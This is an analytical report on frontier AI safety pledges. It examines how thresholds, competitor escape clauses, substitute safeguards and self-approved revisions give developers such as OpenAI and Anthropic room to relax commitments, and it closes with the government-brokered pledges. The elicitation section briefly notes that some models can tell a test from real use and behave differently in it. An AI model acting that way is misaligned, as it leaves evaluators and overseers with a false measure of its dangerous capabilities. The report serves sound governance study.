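# Escape Clauses, Alternative Compliance and Revisable Thresholds in Frontier AI Safety Pledges

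## What the pledges are and where they leave room

In frontier AI safety pledges, companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models, called "frontier" models, promise to test them for severe dangers and to hold back or protect any that prove dangerous. Frontier models are all general-purpose models, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as able to perform a wide variety of tasks. That breadth is worrying because a model that is good at chemistry and at patient explanation may also be good at explaining a nerve agent. Most of the pledges cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act with a high degree of autonomy.

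A company usually puts its promises in a *safety framework*, its published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable AI models. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. A *government-brokered pledge* is a voluntary promise that several companies make together at a government's request.

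### The if-then promise

Most frameworks take the form of if-then commitments, which Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) explains for newcomers. If a model has a certain capability, the company must have certain safeguards in place, and it will delay release or even development until it does. A *threshold* is the level of capability or risk at which a pledge requires the company to act. A *safeguard* is a measure that limits misuse, theft or harmful behaviour of a model.

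In an example Karnofsky works through at length, the threshold is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The notes give rough figures: a person with a college education but no deep expertise, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and a chance of success above 10 percent. Once a model can do this, the developer may offer it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which anyone with a copy can run and alter). A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it.

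The pledges appeal to companies partly because people who expect dangerous models soon and people who expect them never can sign the same sentence. The second group expects to have to do little more than some testing. Nobody has to slow down today. The promise also gives testing teams a definite question to answer and security teams a date to plan for. Karnofsky, who had worked on early versions of the idea with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also hoped that companies would try out rules that governments could later make compulsory.

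Pledges of this form have had some effect. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report, in the second update to that year's *International AI Safety Report*, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each applied stronger safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models could help with biological weapons. But Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and thought the approach would eventually need outside auditors and regulation.

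### The instruments, by date

- July 2023: seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House's request. Eight more follow in September, in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).
- 19 September 2023: the first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) takes effect.
- May 2024: sixteen companies at the AI Seoul Summit agree to publish frameworks. Four more join later.
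- By December 2025: twelve companies have published one, by the count in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), which METR has since updated.
- 2025: the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks its signatories to keep a framework and send each update to the EU's AI Office.
- 2025: California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.
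- 29 September 2026: President Trump and the heads of several AI companies sign a voluntary White House Accord on internal controls and outside audits, the subject of the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

The White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and the Accord are government-brokered pledges. SB 53 is a statute, and the EU Code is a voluntary document that helps companies comply with one.

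### One pledge, five openings

A hypothetical company might pledge that if a model scores above 60 percent on a test of virology laboratory skills, the company will put in place a filter that blocks dangerous questions about pathogens before releasing the model. This is more definite than most real pledges, few of which depend on a test score. It still leaves five things open: who sets the 60 percent threshold, who runs the test, what may replace the filter, who may rewrite the pledge, and when outsiders find out.

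The company set the 60 itself and does not explain in the pledge why it is not 40. The underlying question is whether a novice with the model could build a weapon. Karnofsky pointed out that the experiment that would answer this directly is impractical, most obviously because it would mean producing and releasing dangerous weapons. Developers therefore use quicker tests that are easier than the real task. It is reassuring when a model fails an easy test, but a model that passes may or may not be dangerous, and the company decides where to draw the line. Bengio and colleagues found no established way to check, before a model's release, the level of risk its developer has chosen to accept. The EU Code and SB 53 also leave developers to define their own thresholds.

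Some companies measure *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to what other available models already pose, so their baseline moves as other models are released. A sensible argument for this approach is that withholding help anyone can get elsewhere prevents little harm. But if every company uses it, total risk can grow substantially through releases that each appear to add little. If a rival releases an unfiltered model that scores 65, the invented company can argue that its own 66 adds almost nothing, and the next developer can argue the same about 67.

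Whether a model reaches a threshold also depends on how the test is run. Suppose it scores 54 when testers ask each question once, and 66 when they let it try each question several times and keep the best answer. Both scores are genuine, but only the higher one triggers the filter. Testers call the effort to draw out a model's full ability "elicitation", and METR found that seven of the twelve frameworks state an intention to do it properly. Weak elicitation need not be deliberate. Anthropic reported in October 2024 that some of its own evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, though it thought a substantial underestimate unlikely. Some models can also tell a test from real use and behave differently in it. The usual remedy is *external review*, an assessment by a body that the company does not control. How much it helps depends on the terms, since a reviewer who sees only the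 54 and has no access to the model can check little beyond the arithmetic.

Now suppose nobody disputes the score of 66, but the filter also blocks vaccine researchers. The company drops the filter and limits the virology features to customers whose identity it has checked. This is *alternative compliance*, which means meeting a requirement by a measure other than the one named, or by paying instead. The substitute may well be better than the filter. The weakness is that the company judges whether the two are equivalent while it has a product waiting to ship. A pledge can also leave the choice of safeguard open from the start. The Carnegie Endowment piece noted in 2024 that Google DeepMind's framework at that time did not tie safeguards to particular capability levels and let the company choose them case by case.

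An *escape clause* goes further than substitution because it releases the promiser from a duty when stated conditions hold, without requiring anything in its place. The most important kind in AI is the *competitor clause*, whose condition is what rival developers do. Karnofsky suggested one for early voluntary pledges that would let a company stop complying if some developer outside the system is close to building more capable models, since a promise that binds only careful companies could give careless ones the lead. That is a real problem, and without such a clause, a company that foresaw it might refuse to promise anything. But whether a rival is "close to" building such models is a matter of opinion, and the clause leaves that judgment to the company that wants to be released.

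The company may also change the pledge instead of the model. A *revision clause* says who may change the pledge, how, and with what notice. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison contain some provision for updating, while nine contain conditions for halting deployment. Updating is reasonable in itself, given how young the science of testing is. METR's index of these documents, *Published company policies*, lists nine numbered versions of Anthropic's policy since 2023. But the companies make these changes without anyone else's consent. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) criticises the laboratories for this, and cites a revision that Anthropic made without consulting affected parties, safety researchers or governments.

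*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of company frameworks. It counted a change as material if it altered the commitment's scope, trigger, responsible actor, strength of obligation, disclosure or consequence. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. For 64 percent of the material changes, the company's own account of the revision did not disclose both that the specific commitment had changed and in which direction. The figure falls to 30 percent if an account gets credit for naming the general class of commitment. A language model did the first round of coding and no second person coded independently, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution, but the share of changes that weakened or removed a commitment is well above half.

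The last opening is timing, including the *reporting lag* between a decision, release or incident and the moment outsiders learn of it. If the invented company releases its model in March and publishes the score in June, the public will have had access to an unfiltered model for three months before anyone could object. SB 53 also permits some lag, giving a developer thirty days to publish a materially changed framework and the reasons for the change. The words "before release" leave out any model that the company uses only internally, and leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they sell.

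### Broken, excused or changed

Suppose the model scores 66 and goes on sale without the filter. Apart from a substitute safeguard, this could have happened in three quite different ways.

If the pledge stood as written and nothing in it excused the company, the company broke its promise. If the pledge contained a competitor clause and a rival really had met its condition, the pledge's own terms allowed the release. If the company raised the threshold from 60 to 70 on Monday and released the model on Tuesday, it changed its promise and was in full compliance on Tuesday. Users get the same unfiltered model in all three cases, and critics often call all of them "breaking a commitment". That is understandable, but it makes it hard to see what a better-drafted pledge would fix. For example, a penalty for breach would not address the Monday revision, but a notice period might.

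Anthropic's testing schedule is a small example of a company both breaching a commitment and changing it. Its 2023 policy required a round of evaluations every three months. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished the latest round three days late, and listed this among the instances in which it had not met the full letter of the policy. The new version of the policy, issued at the same time, lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. A three-day delay is trivial for safety, and the reason for the longer interval is plausible. Still, the late tests breached the existing rule, while the revision changed the rule so that the same delay would comply.

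### When a pledge is enforceable

In this report, a pledge is *enforceable* when someone other than the promiser can establish a breach and impose consequences for it.

To establish a breach of the virology pledge, an outsider would need to know which version of the text applied on the day of release, what the model scored, how the testers got that score, and whether the filter or an allowed substitute was running. Each of the five openings makes one of these facts unavailable or leaves it to the company's judgement. The penalty for a breach might be a regulator's fine, a court order, a customer's right to cancel, or expulsion from a group the company needs to belong to. Bad publicity is also a penalty, but nobody can count on being able to impose it.

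The White House Accord does more to identify breaches than to penalize them. An independent auditor is to assess whether each company's controls work, which could help to establish a breach. But the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and Trump called the accord "morally binding", so the only consequences of a breach would be a guilty conscience and bad press.

A pledge can be enforceable without being strict. A modest pledge with a fixed threshold and an outside tester may be enforceable when an ambitious one is not, and a pledge with an escape clause can be enforceable if someone other than the company decides when the clause applies.

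### What can count as evidence

The texts of the pledges are the easiest evidence to check, and they show what a company may do without breaking its word. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. It cautions that published documents alone cannot show whether companies put their commitments into practice. A company that promises little in public may have stronger procedures internally.

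Evidence of how companies behave comes from particular releases, missed deadlines and rewritten clauses. These cases are few, and much of the record comes from the companies themselves, so they are better evidence that companies use openings in their pledges than of how often they do. Statutes and court filings show whether outsiders have any means of imposing consequences on a company. SB 53 and the EU Code are recent, and in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues thought it too early to judge in detail how such requirements would affect practice.

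Economic theory can help assess whether a pledge with a way out can hold better than one without, but its answers are only as reliable as its assumptions about what the parties want and can observe. Older pledges on pollution, insurance, clothing factories and nuclear plants can provide a record of what happened after signing. They are only loosely comparable to AI pledges, mainly because emissions are much easier to measure than what a model can do.

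## How company safety frameworks let requirements change

OpenAI and Anthropic both state how a competitor's behaviour can change their own duties. OpenAI promises safeguards but reserves the right to relax them if a rival releases a dangerous model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic makes unconditional promises only about what it thinks it can deliver on its own. Its promise to hold back its most powerful models applies only if it is clearly ahead or its rivals are also being careful.

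OpenAI has two documents in force. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains its voluntary promises, and the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets California's SB 53 and the EU Code. When it published the governance framework, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would change the Preparedness Framework, and a rewrite was already under way in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September the company was still applying the existing thresholds to a new model, Astra, according to *Path to Astra* (2026).

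Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is at version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026. The comparison with Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon uses frameworks they published in 2025, and any of these five companies may have changed the wording of its framework since.

### Thresholds in words and in numbers

Most thresholds are described in words rather than set as scores. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. A model has High capability if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical capability if it opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. By OpenAI's definition, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can give meaningful help to a novice who wants to make a known threat. It reaches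 Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering cycle of a biological threat without human intervention.

OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models that reach its High capability threshold. For models that reach the Critical threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, and it promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The company writes that standard itself, so it has a good deal of control over how long the halt lasts.

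Words like "meaningful" and "highly dangerous" are open to interpretation. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many" well-protected critical systems, but OpenAI does not say how many. Its threshold for AI that improves AI is easier to measure. One way to reach Critical is to produce a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. An outsider could roughly check this, but only after the acceleration has lasted several months, so OpenAI calls the measure a lagging indicator.

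Anthropic has a similar threshold for automated research, which matters more than its other thresholds because several of the company's commitments depend on it. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly the cause. In Anthropic's example, if computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, which is a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

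This is a lot of acceleration, and a company could get substantial help from its models without reaching it. Version 3.4 makes explicit that the test is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress is much faster than it would be without AI tools. Anthropic says it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend might simply continue. It has revised the definition twice since February 2026 and concedes that the threshold has been hard to define.

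xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 had actual numbers in it. To deploy a model, the company wanted it to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about dangerous subjects, and to lie less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. An outsider who had the questions could check both. But the first number measures how often a model refuses, and a model that refuses 96 percent of the time may know exactly how to make a nerve agent. As for the second, a limit of one lie in two is not a demanding standard of honesty.

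The companies also differ in what they compare a model with. OpenAI measures a model's help to a novice against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons depends on whether a team would need a world-leading specialist if the best AI models available were those of 2023. Amazon's framework of February 2025 instead depended on whether a model gave material help beyond other publicly available research or tools. Microsoft's framework, from the same month, used currently available tools as the baseline, including models whose weights anyone can download. Meta set an even higher bar, applying its Critical level to a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic scenario.

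Suppose a novice has a 1 percent chance of making a pathogen with the tools of 2021, an 8 percent chance with today's public models, and a 10 percent chance with a new model. Measured from 2021, the new model adds nine percentage points. Measured from today, it adds two, or none if a competitor releases an equally helpful model first. Because OpenAI uses a fixed baseline, a competitor's release does not change whether OpenAI's model needs safeguards. It can still affect how strong those safeguards must be, because OpenAI's reviewers consider the risk from other companies' models when they decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

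A company can also drop a threshold. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework, saying that other policies and society at large should handle it. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that society could not hope to deal with persuasion at the old Critical level, and that such a framework exists to track risks long before they become problems. Manipulation reappeared a year later in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, but without tiers, because OpenAI considers its approach exploratory. That document also sets a lower bar for severe harm, which includes contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

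### Who decides that a model has reached a threshold

Before each release, OpenAI runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores that it chooses in advance as signs that a model may be dangerous. The framework does not list these scores. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff, which may accept them or ask for deeper tests such as laboratory studies or questioning by human experts. The conclusion rests on "holistic judgment", so neither a high score nor a low one decides it.

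OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or someone they designate) appoints the committee's members for one-year terms and makes the final decision. Leadership can also decide without the committee, which under the framework "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The board can reverse leadership's decision.

OpenAI decides whether to use outside testers. It promises to work with third parties if it thinks a release warrants deeper testing and if such testing is available and feasible. Outsiders now have more access than this wording guarantees. In November 2026, OpenAI described a pilot in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate its models' alignment and the company's safeguards and monitoring. This should make it harder for OpenAI to fool itself or anyone else. But under the published framework, OpenAI's leadership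 still makes the release decision.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They record their reasoning in a Risk Report, a periodic public account of the dangers of the company's models. External review of that report is compulsory only if it covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits too much for a reader to meaningfully judge whether the conclusions are right. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the automated-research threshold.

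This has some logic, since anyone can review a report if the public can read everything important in it. But most people who can read a report cannot evaluate it, and a model could be quite good at helping with weapons without coming near the automated-research threshold. Anthropic decides whether the model is highly capable. The officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body of trustees that elects some of the directors) can each find that the redactions are significant.

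When a review happens, its terms are fairly good. Reviewers may have no financial interest in Anthropic, the Trust must approve them, and they see a nearly unredacted report. Apart from confidential information, they may publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. The Trust can also request a review when the two conditions do not hold. The weak point is timing, because reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it, after the chief executive and the officer have approved it. They then have 30 days to comment. They can embarrass the company over a decision, but the policy gives them no power to stop it.

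### What a rival's behaviour changes

OpenAI's competitor clause comes into play when another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires of itself, on four conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed that the rival's release happened.
- It publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment.
- It assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
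- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

This is narrower than the clause that Karnofsky suggested for early pledges. A rival must already have released something, so a rumoured release is not enough. The adjustment applies only to the same area of capability, so OpenAI could not weaken its protections on biology because a rival had released a reckless cyber model. OpenAI must also announce the change, so relaxing a safeguard quietly would breach the framework. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the blog post that introduced the clause, implies that the announcement comes before the change, but the framework itself does not specify when.

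The other two conditions are weaker than they look. Once an unprotected model is available to everyone, almost any relaxation by OpenAI will appear to add little to the overall risk, for the reason the pathogen example illustrates. And if the rival has no protections at all, even a filter that stops one dangerous question in ten would make OpenAI more protective. The requirement to be more protective than the rival prevents OpenAI from being the least protective company in the market, but it allows OpenAI's standard to fall as that company's standard falls.

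OpenAI judges all four conditions through its usual process, and its leadership makes the final decision. An outsider could see whether OpenAI had made an announcement and could examine any evidence it chose to share, but could not easily test the claim about overall risk. It would also be hard for outsiders to measure how far OpenAI had lowered its safeguards if they did not know how much protection it required before. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman complained that the sections on safeguards generally do not state a level of assurance, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

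The Frontier Governance Framework contains no competitor clause, so in principle OpenAI could relax a safeguard under its other document and still have to show under this one that the remaining risk was acceptable. It is unclear how much protection this offers, because OpenAI also decides what risk is acceptable.

Google DeepMind has been vaguer than OpenAI. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it presented its mitigations as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It did not include a list of conditions like OpenAI's.

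Anthropic turns the clause around. The first version of its policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. Now the duty to delay arises only in certain competitive situations. Appendix A of version 3.4 lists three scenarios:

- **Anthropic in the lead.** Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed until it has one or no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
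- **Competitors have strong safety measures.** There is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay if necessary until it does.
- **General upleveling.** There is strong evidence that one competitor has adopted a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

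Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model and two rivals are a few months behind, one careful and the other careless. The lead scenario doesn't apply because Anthropic is not far enough ahead, and the scenario in which everyone has strong safety measures doesn't apply because one rival is careless. Anthropic has therefore not committed to stop in a close race with at least one reckless participant, which is the situation that worries most people about AI competition. If the careful rival has a better protection, Anthropic should try to copy it, but it has not promised to wait.

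Anthropic left this gap on purpose. It shares Karnofsky's worry that if one developer paused alone, careless developers would take the lead, and it thinks careful ones could then lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the appendix does not cover. That may well be true, but nobody could show that the company had failed to "strongly consider" a pause.

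The two designs also treat missing information differently. If OpenAI cannot find out what a rival has done, its safeguards stay in place, because it must rigorously confirm the rival's actions before relaxing any of them. Anthropic may carry on in the same situation, because its duty to delay begins only when it has clear or strong evidence. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information and will have to use its best judgment. Such gaps will probably be common, since companies are secretive about unreleased models.

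Anthropic's promises are firmer than OpenAI's in at least one area, protection against known biological weapons. If a competitor released an unprotected model that could help a novice make such a weapon, OpenAI's clause would allow it to weaken its own protections. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing protections against that threat regardless of what other companies do. Its duties depend on competitors' actions mainly for models powerful enough to automate research.

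In a close race with competitors, Anthropic commits to a procedure rather than a delay. The procedure applies if the company finds that AI systems like its own are imposing a high level of risk across the industry and the company justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its own contribution is relatively small. The Risk Report must then compare Anthropic's models and protections with those of competitors and explain how the comparison affected the decision, what benefits the company expects from continuing, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the report.

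This is more than other companies offer when they compare themselves with their rivals. Anthropic would have to admit publicly that the absolute risk from its own product was high, which would be awkward, and the Trust could refuse. But Anthropic still decides whether an argument played a "major" role or only a supporting one.

### Room for substitute safeguards

OpenAI's framework would plainly permit the switch from a filter to customer identity checks in the virology example. To show that malicious users cannot cause severe harm, OpenAI needs at least one of three arguments for each plausible route to harm: that these users will be unable to get dangerous answers from the model, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. In an appendix, OpenAI lists safeguards that could support each argument, such as training the model to refuse, blocking accounts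 and verifying identity, and cautions that the list is not definitive.

For harm that a model might cause on its own initiative, OpenAI can also argue that the model is not capable enough to carry out the harm autonomously, so no additional safeguard is needed. This is sensible if true, but it makes the decision depend entirely on the capability test. OpenAI's framework is stricter about protecting its systems from theft and intrusion. For High capability models, it requires security practices including multi-factor authentication, independent security audits and round-the-clock monitoring.

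Together, the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model. OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards as a whole, which also included monitoring and restricted access, to be sufficient. Readers of the framework cannot tell whether 91.5 percent exceeded the requirement or whether 80 percent would have been enough.

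Anthropic also allows substitution, but sets a rough minimum standard. Its protections against known chemical and biological weapons include filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, which are separate models that screen questions and answers for dangerous content. The specifics may change if the replacements are at least as robust. An outside tester could in principle compare a new version with the first one, because the first filters exist and people have attacked them. For more capable models, Anthropic no longer lists controls. It recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that the risk is low and describes what the argument will "likely" require, but it does not commit to meeting these recommendations unless other companies do.

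The remaining frameworks of 2025 mostly specified the result and left the method open, and in each case the company itself decided whether its safeguards worked. Google DeepMind asked for a safety case, a structured argument that a model's risks are acceptable, which one of its own governance bodies had to find adequate before general release. Meta would hold back a High-risk model until mitigations had reduced the risk to "moderate". Microsoft required further review and mitigation for models it rated high or critical, and Amazon promised not to deploy a model above its thresholds without appropriate safeguards.

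### Who can rewrite the rules, and when outsiders hear

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust, whose consent it does not need. Anthropic must publish the new version on or before the date it takes effect and record the differences in a change log, but it does not have to give advance notice.

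OpenAI revises the Preparedness Framework through the same process it uses for releases, in which the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and leadership decides. The board can intervene, but changes do not need its approval. The company promises to review the document at least once a year but does not commit to giving notice of changes or publishing a change log, although the 2025 version came with a useful log of twelve entries.

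OpenAI has more formal rules for updating its governance framework. The legal department oversees updates, and material ones go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of the company's Irish subsidiary "for oversight". OpenAI then publishes the changes and its justification within 30 days of the update, so a new rule may have been in use for a month before OpenAI explains it publicly.

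Of the other companies' frameworks, Microsoft's from 2025 was the most specific. Its Chief Responsible AI Officer would review changes before adoption, and the company would publish them when it adopted them, "where appropriate". Microsoft also planned to discuss possible improvements every six months. Google DeepMind and Amazon committed to revisiting their frameworks at least once a year.

A company can also change what it does without changing the policy. Anthropic commits either to keep its protections as described in its Risk Reports or to report noteworthy departures, generally in the next report. Reports come out every three to six months, and each may describe the situation up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic weakened a protection just after the date a report describes, the public might therefore not learn of it for about seven months, even if Anthropic kept to the schedule.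 Anthropic does say it should make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

OpenAI publishes its test results and reasoning for "major deployments", and may summarise or redact them. Under the governance framework, it also considers every six months whether to update the published safety report on each of its most capable models. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU Code. OpenAI has been releasing models so frequently that the second exception may often apply.

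### The case for discretion

Anthropic's first policy specified how much computing power testers should use to draw out a model's abilities, and how large a safety margin to leave below each threshold. By October 2024 the company had dropped these figures, along with tests specified in advance. It explained that fixed tests can miss new dangers or raise false alarms, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. It later regarded fixed lists of controls for future models as "overly rigid". This is plausible, because someone writing a list of safeguards in 2023 could not have included defences against tricks that nobody had yet invented, and a company that must follow an obsolete list will waste effort on it.

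OpenAI adds that it now releases models more often and so needs tests it can run quickly and keep adapting. Discretion can also make a company more careful. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had but could not rule it out. A rule based on a single test score might have placed those models below the threshold.

Terms such as "sufficiently minimize" and "strong argument" leave readers unable to predict what a company will do. Two well-informed outsiders, given the framework and a full set of test results, might disagree about whether the company would release the model, and neither could show that the other was wrong. They would agree if the test were xAI's limit of 1 in 20. Under the vaguer terms, any decision the company took would be compatible with its promise, so the promise is unlikely to reassure anyone who does not already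 trust the company.

The xAI example also shows that a predictable, precise limit is not much use if it limits the wrong quantity. So the companies have a good argument that somebody must be able to update the tests and judge the safeguards. But this doesn't show that the company selling the model should be the one to do it, or that changes should take effect without warning. Anthropic concedes much of this. It acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and thinks that third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate. Anthropic and its critics disagree largely about how much it should promise before such third parties exist.

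All seven companies decide for themselves whether a model has reached a threshold. The table compares the rest.

| Company and text | Threshold | What rivals' models can change | Substitute safeguards | Revision and notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Described in words; help to novices measured against 2021 tools | May lower safeguards in the same area, on four conditions | Any that "sufficiently minimize" the risk; firmer list for security | Leadership decides; no notice period |
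| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Tiers described in words; none for manipulation | No competitor clause | Any that bring risk to an acceptable level | Legal department oversees; change log within 30 days afterwards |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Described in words, with some figures for automated research | Duty to delay depends on a clear lead or on careful rivals | Must be as robust as existing protections; "strong argument" recommended for stronger models | Board approves after consulting the Trust; published on or before the effective date, with a change log |
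| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Described in words | Adoption may depend on what others do | Safety case that an internal body accepts | Review at least yearly |
| Meta, 2025 | "Uniquely" enables a catastrophic scenario (Critical) | Help available elsewhere is no longer unique | Any that reduce the risk to "moderate" | Provides for updates |
| xAI, August 2025 | Numerical limits on answers to restricted queries and on dishonesty | Limits do not refer to rivals | Any that keep the model within the limits | Provides for updates |
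| Microsoft, 2025 | Risk levels described in words | Baseline moves with available tools and open models | Further review and mitigation at high or critical risk | Responsible AI chief reviews; published on adoption "where appropriate" |
| Amazon, 2025 | Described in words | Baseline moves with public research and tools | "Appropriate" safeguards | Review at least yearly |

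## What the government-brokered pledges say

A company that writes its own safety framework can include a weak clause without anyone else's consent. A government-brokered pledge could be stricter, because the government and rival companies can object to the draft. The three main pledges of this kind for frontier AI are the White House commitments of July 2023, the Seoul commitments of May 2024 and the White House Accord of September 2026. Only the Seoul commitments include a promise to hold back a dangerous model, and they leave each company to define "dangerous" for itself.

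### The White House commitments of July 2023

The law firm WilmerHale's briefing *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) lists the first seven signatories as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text of their eight commitments.

Where a commitment mentions particular models, it covers only generative models that are "overall more powerful" than the industry frontier of the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies' promises were therefore mostly about their next models rather than the ones they were already selling. The companies did not explain how to measure overall power. A model slightly worse than GPT-4 at most things but much better at virology would probably have fallen outside the pledge, though it might have been more dangerous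 than any model the pledge covered.

The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. They gave no date and did not specify whether a state law would count. California's SB 53 now covers some of the same issues, so a company could argue that part of its pledge has already lapsed.

None of the eight commitments has a deadline or a numerical measure, but an outsider could at least check for a few of the things the companies promised:

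- Internal and external red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) for all major public releases, covering biological, chemical and cyber risks and the ability of models to copy themselves.
- A public report on each significant new release, with the safety evaluations, the model's important limitations and the results of adversarial tests.
- A bounty, contest or prize for people who find flaws, or the inclusion of AI systems in an existing bug bounty programme.
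- A forum in which companies share safety standards and information about new risks.

Researchers later scored the companies on their compliance, but each company decides which releases are "major" or "significant", and it may leave out results on dangerous capabilities if it thinks publishing them would be irresponsible. The other commitments are harder to check. The companies promised to "invest" in protecting unreleased model weights, to prioritise research on societal risks, and to develop AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change. They also promised to develop ways of marking AI-made images and sound, but the marking applies only to systems they introduce after the method is ready, and they set no date for that.

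More seriously, the companies did not promise to do anything in particular if a test went badly. A company could red-team a new model thoroughly, discover that it gives useful help with nerve agents, release it anyway, and still keep all eight commitments. The White House's introduction mentions a duty to make sure products are safe before the public gets them, but none of the commitments makes this a condition of release.

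### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

The companies at Seoul promised to act on bad results. The sixteen original signatories included most of the large American developers, as well as companies from Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, holds a copy of the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

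Each company must set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless it adequately mitigates them. It must have processes under which it continues with a model only if it assesses that the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds. "In the extreme", the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risk below the thresholds.

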